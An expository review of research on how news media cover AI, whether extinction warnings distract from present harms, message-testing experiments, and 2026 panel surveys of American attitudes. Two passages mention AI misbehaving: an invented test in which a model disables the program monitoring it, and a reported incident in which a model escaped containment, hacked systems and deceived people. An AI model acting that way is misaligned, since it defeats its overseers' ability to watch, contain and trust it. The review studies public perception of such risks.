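In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied who had "standing" in the news, meaning whom journalists let speak for themselves instead of only writing about them. The study covered articles from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. Businesspeople and scientists featured prominently, and journalists supplied much of the context in their own voice. The articles mostly framed AI in terms of progress or economic consequences,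 less often in terms of ethics, and usually took a favourable view.

In the three American newspapers, three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company. Of these 155 articles, 51% stressed benefits, compared with 14% of the 35 that cited politicians or officials. Only eight articles cited activists, and seven of those stressed costs. Vicsek and colleagues counted academics as having a stake in AI when they described systems they were building, and found that these academics also tended to speak well of their own work.

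In the invented safety test described earlier, a model switched off the program monitoring it. A reporter covering the test has three hours to write the article. The company's press office replies in ten minutes, offers an interview with the lead tester, and says that the model did this in two of 1,000 trials. The tester calls the result proof that the testing works. A professor replies the next morning, after the deadline, and couldn't have checked the number anyway without access to the model. The article will probably present the event as a fault that testers caught, even if the reporter doesn't want to flatter the company. If a campaign group had called first and described the test as a rehearsal for losing control of AI, the same reporter might have written an alarming article.

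The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 British and American outlets mentioned 300 of the most cited academic AI specialists, up to September 2019. The 16% of specialists with ties to industry received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations, and more than half of the 300 received no mentions at all. British technology journalists said they return to people who reliably give quick, usable quotes. Some admitted taking quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, which helps the same few names spread. It is unclear whether industry ties lead to media attention or the reverse, since companies also hire academics who are already famous.

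Companies also supply many of the numbers. The specialists Fermiano and Goerg interviewed thought it was nearly impossible to verify developers' claims independently. In a survey of 90 journalists from 32 countries, 31% named industry public relations material as a main source of information on AI, and 49% named academic journals. The journalists volunteered for the survey, and half had never written about AI.

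Whom newspapers quote can also influence who counts as an expert on the problem. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Some articles called industry insiders "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One article named industry figures but mentioned civil society groups and academics only collectively, as people who warn about lost jobs, disinformation and disrupted elections. The study covers only one newspaper over three months and does not report how many articles it sampled.

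Reporters also choose sources to suit a story they already have in mind. One of Fermiano and Goerg's specialists described calls from journalists who ask, "Can you just quickly tell me why this thing is bad?" The subject of an article affects both its sources and its tone. Coverage of a product launch, for example, quotes developers and reports good news, while coverage of a wrongful arrest quotes lawyers and reports bad news. The gap between 71% and 12% in the table is too large to blame on chance. For these reasons, though, it does not measure how much changing an article's sources would change the article.

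Even among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38% of those in *The New York Times* stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the *Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues read these articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own criticism.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

British headlines from the first months after ChatGPT's release give a much darker impression. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. The largest group, 37%, warned of impending danger, and another 26% explained what AI was or described a new product. Only a minority were about helpful uses. However, the danger theme included headlines about robots taking people's jobs as well as warnings of extinction.

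One headline in the danger group was about Elon Musk's plan to launch a chatbot called TruthGPT, and included his warning of "annihilation". Brennen's team might have counted the same article as coverage of an industry announcement. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about much the same news.

Headlines are also a poor guide to what articles say. Editors write them to attract readers, so a frightening headline can appear above a balanced article. Roe and Perkins required an AI term in the headline and did not analyse the full text, whereas Vicsek and colleagues coded whole articles, in which a warning may be one paragraph among twenty.

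Findings also depend on which newspapers a study includes. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, compared headlines from ten American and European newspapers in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409, while positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%. The study also measured "AI anxiety" with an index based on features associated with clickbait, uncertainty about the future and the portrayal of AI as an independent, humanlike agent. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers such as the *San Francisco Chronicle* but fell by 7% in national ones such as *The New York Times*.

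*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026, *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*) is a content analysis of generative AI coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. It examines whom the newspapers quoted, which effects of the technology they discussed, and whom they held responsible for causing and solving ethical problems. The newspapers discussed effects on society and the economy most often, and they attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. For example, an article about students cheating with a chatbot could hold individuals responsible by focusing on the students' dishonesty, or society by focusing on the failure of companies and schools to set rules.

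An article that attributes responsibility to society identifies both a cause and a remedy, in Entman's terms, which makes regulation seem a more natural response than personal caution. This attribution does not make the article alarmist or favourable to industry. For example, an article can present companies as responsible for fixing bias while repeating without question all their claims about what their systems can do.

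An article that warns about AI may also reflect a newspaper's general habits. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, summed up the moral of each article in a sentence and a few keywords, and rated it as positive, neutral or negative. Words such as "risk", "greed" and "skepticism" were more typical of the morals drawn from North American articles, while words such as "progress" and "cooperation" were less typical.

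The researchers then compared these articles with 4,000 others from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America, articles about AI had an estimated 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for the others. Articles about AI in the other regions were less likely to be negative, with an estimated chance of 13% to 15%.

Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from the other regions. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with similar sentiment, the gap shrank to 5 points. They conclude that general negativity in North American news explains much of the difference. This probably overstates the role of general negativity. An article that warns about AI is likely to be rated negative because of the warning, so adjusting for sentiment removes some of the caution they set out to explain. The comparison articles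 are also an imperfect sample of other news, since they all came from a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

The studies also disagree partly because they cover different years. Most of the studies in Brause's review cover a period when businesses were the main source of AI news. Vicsek and colleagues chose a lull in coverage between the 2019 peak and the 2023 surge. Later work largely supports the older finding that industry is prominent, since Barakat still found this in 2024. But it also shows that "largely positive" is a poor description of recent coverage, at least in North America and in headlines.

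### The communities behind extinction warnings

Weiss-Blatt's main argument is that when reporters quote warnings of catastrophe, they rarely mention the two overlapping movements that promoted the idea. The rationality movement, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong, aims to improve reasoning and decision-making. Effective altruism tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, and many of its supporters think that even a small chance of extinction deserves a lot of money and attention. Weiss-Blatt credits three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work.

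These questions are fair, because readers who don't know that three organisations quoted in an article share a funder may mistake them for three independent opinions. But readers trying to judge the risk also need to know whether a warning is correct, and its origin does not show that. Weiss-Blatt calls the movements' scenarios "riddled with holes" but spends little of the essay identifying the holes, and adds that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" to those who repeat them.

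The main reply is that many of the people who warn of extinction are leading AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 they signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An article would mislead readers as much by presenting the warnings only as the product of a wealthy subculture as by leaving the subculture out.

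Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, on the forum's influence over the DeepMind founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. She thinks this shows how far the movements reach. It also suggests that some of the people best placed to judge the technology found the arguments persuasive, or at least worth hearing. Habryka has a reason to exaggerate the forum's importance, though, and if these researchers all took the idea from the same place, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if each had reached it independently.

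Company leaders who warn of extinction are also invested parties in Vicsek and colleagues' sense, so Weiss-Blatt's questions about motives and money apply to them as much as to a charity. Developers usually praise their own products, and these warnings break that pattern unless they also advertise how powerful the products are. A reporter who quotes Hassabis on extinction could tell readers that he is a prominent AI researcher, runs a company that develops AI and, according to Habryka, has spoken at events organised by the people Weiss-Blatt describes.

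## What headlines and messages about AI risk do in experiments

Weiss-Blatt distrusts extinction warnings because of who promotes them. Other critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. In 2023 people mostly asserted or denied it without evidence. Researchers have since tested part of it by randomly assigning people to read different headlines. Campaigners have also tested which warnings make people want to act.

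### The case that extinction talk distracts

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the argument for regulating them. They also argued that it lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate while other communities have little say. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, had already responded in similar terms to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. They wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that focusing on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people AI affects today.

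Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected statements like these and reconstructed the reasoning as a formal argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
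2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

People with little else in common have made versions of this argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees extinction warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, also wanted the focus on current problems. His position is some evidence against the idea that extinction talk mainly helps technology companies, since he was a senior executive at one of the largest.

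Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute this more to the success of ChatGPT than to fear of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a rule requiring developers to remove biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

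Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group is not neutral. Their examples show that politicians kept working on current harms, but don't show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied to the editorial within a month, and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) developed the reply. The later title refers to the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. By that standard, the editors needed to be almost certain the danger was negligible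 before they dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", and Price doubts they had the expertise to be that certain.

Even if Price is right, extinction warnings could still be a distraction, because a risk that deserves attention can also take it from something else. Price answers that governments need to deal with both kinds of risk and would do so better together. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also argued for talking about both. They think addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

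This dispute is mostly about companies and governments, which researchers cannot randomly assign to hear about extinction or not. But an experiment can test a version of the hypothesis about ordinary readers, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before each one. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

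Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

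Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, a difference in the groups' average answers afterwards estimates the effect of the headlines rather than earlier differences in age, politics or interest in technology.

Participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, "likelihood" was how likely the outcome was in the next ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it occurred. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured only capability. They then realised that the wording of this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they measured those two separately in Study 2 and all three in Study 3.

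The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
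| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, testing them all at that threshold would produce about three false positives (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Adjusting the *p*-values corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence.

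The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Average ratings rose by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 7% and 6% of its four-point range. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 answering one point higher and the rest not changing their answers. When Study 3 used a ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3% of the range and could have been due to chance, so even the clearest effect depended partly on how the researchers asked the question.

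Six of those seven figures are positive, though only the Study 1 result is clearly different from zero. In that study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm too. If extinction headlines distracted people, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen.

The exception is in Study 2, where ratings of how significant immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. The adjusted *p*-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional threshold, but that is a poor reason to ignore the result. The fall also fits a plausible account of distraction, in which a biased hiring program might look minor next to human extinction, even to someone who has just become more convinced that such programs exist.

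In Study 3, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points instead of falling. The published *p*-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that study. The two studies differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. The equally weighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale's range. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these results.

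### Likelihood, impact and worry

In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. Reading about extinction did not reverse that order. In a University of Zurich press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi described participants as "much more worried" about present risks. But the three questions did not measure worry, which can differ from perceived likelihood.

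The impact ratings are harder to explain because participants, on average, thought existential risks would be about as significant, if they occurred, as immediate risks. Human extinction would include the loss of every job, so anyone who took the question literally should have rated it higher. Some people may have given lower ratings to outcomes they found far-fetched, even though they were asked to assume the outcome had happened. Others may have rated every serious harm near the top of the scale, leaving little room to rate extinction higher.

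None of the three ratings measures attention directly. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important participants found other social issues, and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those questions are closer to what critics mean by distraction, but the article focuses on the three ratings.

### How an experiment differs from a newspaper

Participants in these experiments read about extinction without giving up any other news. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about mortgage software that rejects applicants of colour. White's wire editor often rejected stories because they arrived late or he had no room. If extinction stories displace others, readers could hear less about immediate harms and so think about them less, even if reading about extinction does not itself reduce their concern. Researchers would have to study editors' choices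 to find out, because survey experiments remove the competition for space.

The experiments also made sure that people in the headline groups saw the headlines. Outside an experiment, people can scroll past a warning, so its effect on everyone whose feed contains it is probably smaller than its effect on people who had to read it. But five headlines that ChatGPT wrote in one newspaper's style are a weak imitation of real warnings, which people see repeatedly, with photographs and names, from outlets and friends they trust.

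By February 2024, many participants, including those in the control group, had probably come across the previous year's warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more headlines rather than of first encountering the idea. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them by gender and ideology, but people who answer online surveys for money may know more about AI than the general public. Because all three studies took place in the first half of 2024, they cannot show how people would respond after the far heavier coverage of September 2026.

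### Longer texts and different wording

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026. They randomly assigned each person a packet of excerpts from three articles, which was much more to read than five headlines. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 remained. Of these, 97 had read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks, in which one article compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

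The researchers asked about AI before and after the reading and analysed the changes with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more probable if the text had an effect than if it had none. A factor of 1/10 is equally strong evidence for no effect, and a factor near 1 is little evidence either way. Bayes factors therefore have an advantage over *p*-values, which cannot distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

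After reading the Doomsday packet, people took a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly moved, and the evidence favoured no change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about humans losing control of AI, the danger that most extinction warnings describe.

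The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn more sceptical answers whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, but they tested the change within the Doomsday group without comparing it with the change in the other groups, so part of the shift could come from answering an AI survey twice.

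The other 718 people read neutral articles about language models or about the systems that recommend products and videos. The researchers had edited these to make AI sound either humanlike or mechanical. The humanlike version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanical version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". This is close to an equivalence frame, because the facts stayed the same. When the researchers pooled the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Reading humanlike language once seems to have had little effect, although critics often blame such language for inflating both hopes and fears about AI.

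How a message defines AI may matter more than the verbs it uses. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of several definitions of AI. The two most effective definitions increased people's understanding that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to describe it as sentient. Across the test, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed, although people are not always good judges of that.

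Adding detail to a warning also seems to have little effect on concern. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI (Travis M., *Study Report*). About half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem. The rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible "end of all life on earth". Average concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

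A sample of 403 people is too small to establish Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. If people's average scores had a plausible standard deviation of 0.9 points, the margin of error would be about 0.18 points either way, and the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.32. That range includes the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same width. The comparison group had also read a definition of every problem, so the test measured the effect of elaborating on a warning rather than hearing one.

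Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 concerns. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Every concern, including superintelligence, scored above the scale's midpoint of "somewhat concerned", except the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer.

### Messages meant to make people act

People can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

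Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Messages about existential risk came last overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked them fourth.

The technique, maximum difference scaling, makes people pick the most and least compelling message in each question, so they cannot rate every message as important, but it produces only relative scores. If a message appears 100 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 40 times and the least compelling 15 times, a simple score would be (40 − 15)/100, or +0.25. Every question adds one pick of each kind, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, whether all 18 are persuasive or none are. Existential risk came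 last because people found it less compelling than the alternatives, but it could still have had an effect.

Three messages also cover only a small part of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average, which was about zero without it. Better writing might also improve the results for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

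Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a June 2025 survey of five countries. Their co-authors work at Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want the public to demand regulation of AI, and the test supported a strategy they already favoured. But they write that early warnings of extinction moved them to act, and they hope that laws prompted by more immediate harms will also reduce catastrophic risks.

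They suggest the result occurs because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI. A simpler explanation is that many people consider extinction unlikely, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did.

People may find it easier to believe that AI could cause extinction after they learn of a real incident in which AI went wrong. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to a script. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August,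 Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

If this result holds up, it matters for news coverage, because reporters often rely on executives' warnings and seldom explain technical incidents in plain language. But it comes from focus groups, which show how people talk about a message and cannot measure its effect on a population. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and warned that AI is "dehumanizing" instead of claiming that it makes people dumber, and either change could have helped.

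Participants supported specific rules, such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners who want such rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) goes further and advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and instead explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public.

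### Opposing arguments and the passage of time

Most of these tests showed people only one side. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), for example, tested positive and negative messages about AI's environmental impact in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation.

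News articles often include both a warning and a reply to it, and a reader who accepts both may finish with the same view they started with. Experiments that present only one side therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary coverage. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI alongside its script on safety. Participants doubted the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy, and did not accept that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. A company with more at stake might have written a more persuasive script.

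In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied an event where the audience also heard objections. In March 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions.

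Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their estimate, 29 raised it, and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

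This pattern suggests that arguments about extinction most affect people who have not heard them before, which would also help to explain why a few more headlines have so little effect. But the study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Only about half of the audience completed both surveys. Some may have raised their answers because they had just listened to the speaker for an hour. The objections also came from a moderator, who would challenge a speaker much less forcefully than someone who believed them.

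None of these researchers questioned people again days or weeks later, although Iyengar and colleagues waited 24 hours after their last newscast. The long-run influence of the news depends heavily on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a set of headlines raises a rating by 0.25 points and a person sees a similar set every week. If a fraction *f* of the effect survives from one week to the next, the total rise approaches 0.25/(1 − *f*). That is about 0.28 points if a tenth survives, barely more than the effect of a single exposure, and 1.25 points, almost a third of the scale, if four-fifths survives. An experiment that ends after ten minutes cannot distinguish between these cases.

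## A survey that interviewed the same Americans twice in 2026

A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so it can track their opinions over months of news and detect changes that don't show up in the overall totals.

Suppose 40% of 1,000 Americans say in spring that AI worries them, and 40% say so again in summer. Perhaps nobody changed. Or perhaps 100 people became worried while another 100 stopped:

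| | Worried in summer | Not worried in summer | Total in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried in spring | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Not worried in spring | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total in summer | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The net change is the difference between the two totals, which is zero. The gross change is the number of people who switched, which is 200. Polls that interview different people each time give only the totals, which are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 800 people switching. If news stories frightened 100 people and reassured 100 others, separate polls would make it look as if the stories had no effect.

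### Two interviews, four months apart

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a panel survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The survey covered 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times.

| Answer | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change among people interviewed twice | 95% interval |
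|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 points | +9.0 to +16.1 |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −7.1 | −10.1 to −4.0 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, rose sharply. All of the increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while mild opposition fell from 18% to 16%. Opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats.

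Expectations about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years hardly changed. The data are consistent with anything from a five-point fall to a two-point rise, so the small fall observed could be due to chance. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was also steady, at 78% in the first interview and 76% in the second.

Interviewing the same people twice makes such estimates more precise, because lasting differences between individuals cancel out. The interval for data centre opposition is 7.1 points wide, and would be 9.7 if the calculation treated the two waves as unrelated samples.

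People who drop out of a panel may differ from those who stay, but only 89 of the original 1,330 dropped out. The first interview might also have made people pay more attention to data centres. That is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because separate polls by the company Public First found a similar one. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July. The partisan pattern differed from Annenberg's, however, with opposition in the Public First polls rising by 20 points among people who had voted for Kamala Harris and by only about eight among Donald Trump's voters.

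### How many people changed their minds

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also calculated test-retest correlations, which measure how closely people's answers in the first interview match their answers in the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, so spring answers account for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in summer answers. People who were more pessimistic than average in spring usually still were in summer, but many had changed their answers.

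The correlation for data centres was 0.55. A correlation is unaffected by any shift that everyone shares, so this figure does not measure the rise in opposition. If every respondent had moved one step towards opposition, the correlation would have been 1.

The width of the intervals allows a rough estimate of how many people changed their answers in either direction. On a yes-or-no measure, such as whether someone expects a negative effect, each person's change is +1, 0 or −1. The variance of those changes is *s* − *d*², where *s* is the share of people who switched and *d* is the net change. For negative expectations, the interval implies a standard error of about 1.9 points. After weighting, the 1,241 people provide as much information as about 743 people chosen at random, so the variance is about 743 × 0.019², or 0.27. The net change is close to zero, so about 27% of people switched. Roughly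 13% began to expect a negative effect and 14% stopped expecting one.

The same calculation for data centres gives about 26%, with roughly 19% moving into opposition and 7% moving out of it. These figures assume that weighting affects changes in answers as much as it affects the answers themselves. If they are about right, people changed their minds equally often on both questions, but most of those who switched on data centres moved into opposition.

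Some of this switching is probably noise, since a person torn between "somewhat negative" and "equally positive and negative" might choose either on a given day. A third interview would help separate noise from real change. If the switching is only noise, people's first and third answers should match as closely as their first and second, but if their views are drifting, the first and third should match less closely.

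### Fresh samples and different questions

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans about AI's effects on society. Although it calls its pool of volunteers a "panel", it draws a new sample from the pool for each poll rather than following the same people. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June.

The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If December's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so a 13-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. At least 13% of Americans must have changed their answer, but the totals are consistent with as many as 81% having changed it.

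Concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March to 43% in the June poll. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June. Only a panel could show whether the people who became more worried about human extinction were the same ones who stopped expecting job losses in their industry.

YouGov's rise ended eight months before the Annenberg panel began, so it does not contradict Annenberg's flat result. The drop from YouGov's 47% to Annenberg's 42% also does not show that Americans became more hopeful in between, because the two surveys offered different middle answers. About a third of people chose Annenberg's, that AI's effects would be equally positive and negative, while only 16% chose YouGov's "neither positive nor negative". Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are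 negative than positive* that many people take a middle answer when a survey offers one.

Combining results from different polling companies to show a trend can be misleading, as polls on data centres show. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data centre. The Washington Times (2026) dates that poll to 2 to 18 March, when Annenberg was finding 49% opposed. Nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side, whereas 30% of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre. In May, a poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners put opposition at 34%. Plotting Gallup's figure and then Milltown's would suggest that opposition had halved in two months, but the surveys that repeated their own questions found it rising.

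### What turned people against data centres

The Annenberg panel did not record which news people saw. It asked how much they had heard about AI, but not how much they had heard about data centres, so they could have read far more about data centres without changing their answer. Explaining the rise in opposition therefore requires other evidence.

Direct experience can explain little of the opposition to data centres. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a Milltown poll in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. Milltown advises AI companies, which may like the idea that opponents don't live near data centres. But Axios also reports a Pew Research Center finding that living near an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views.

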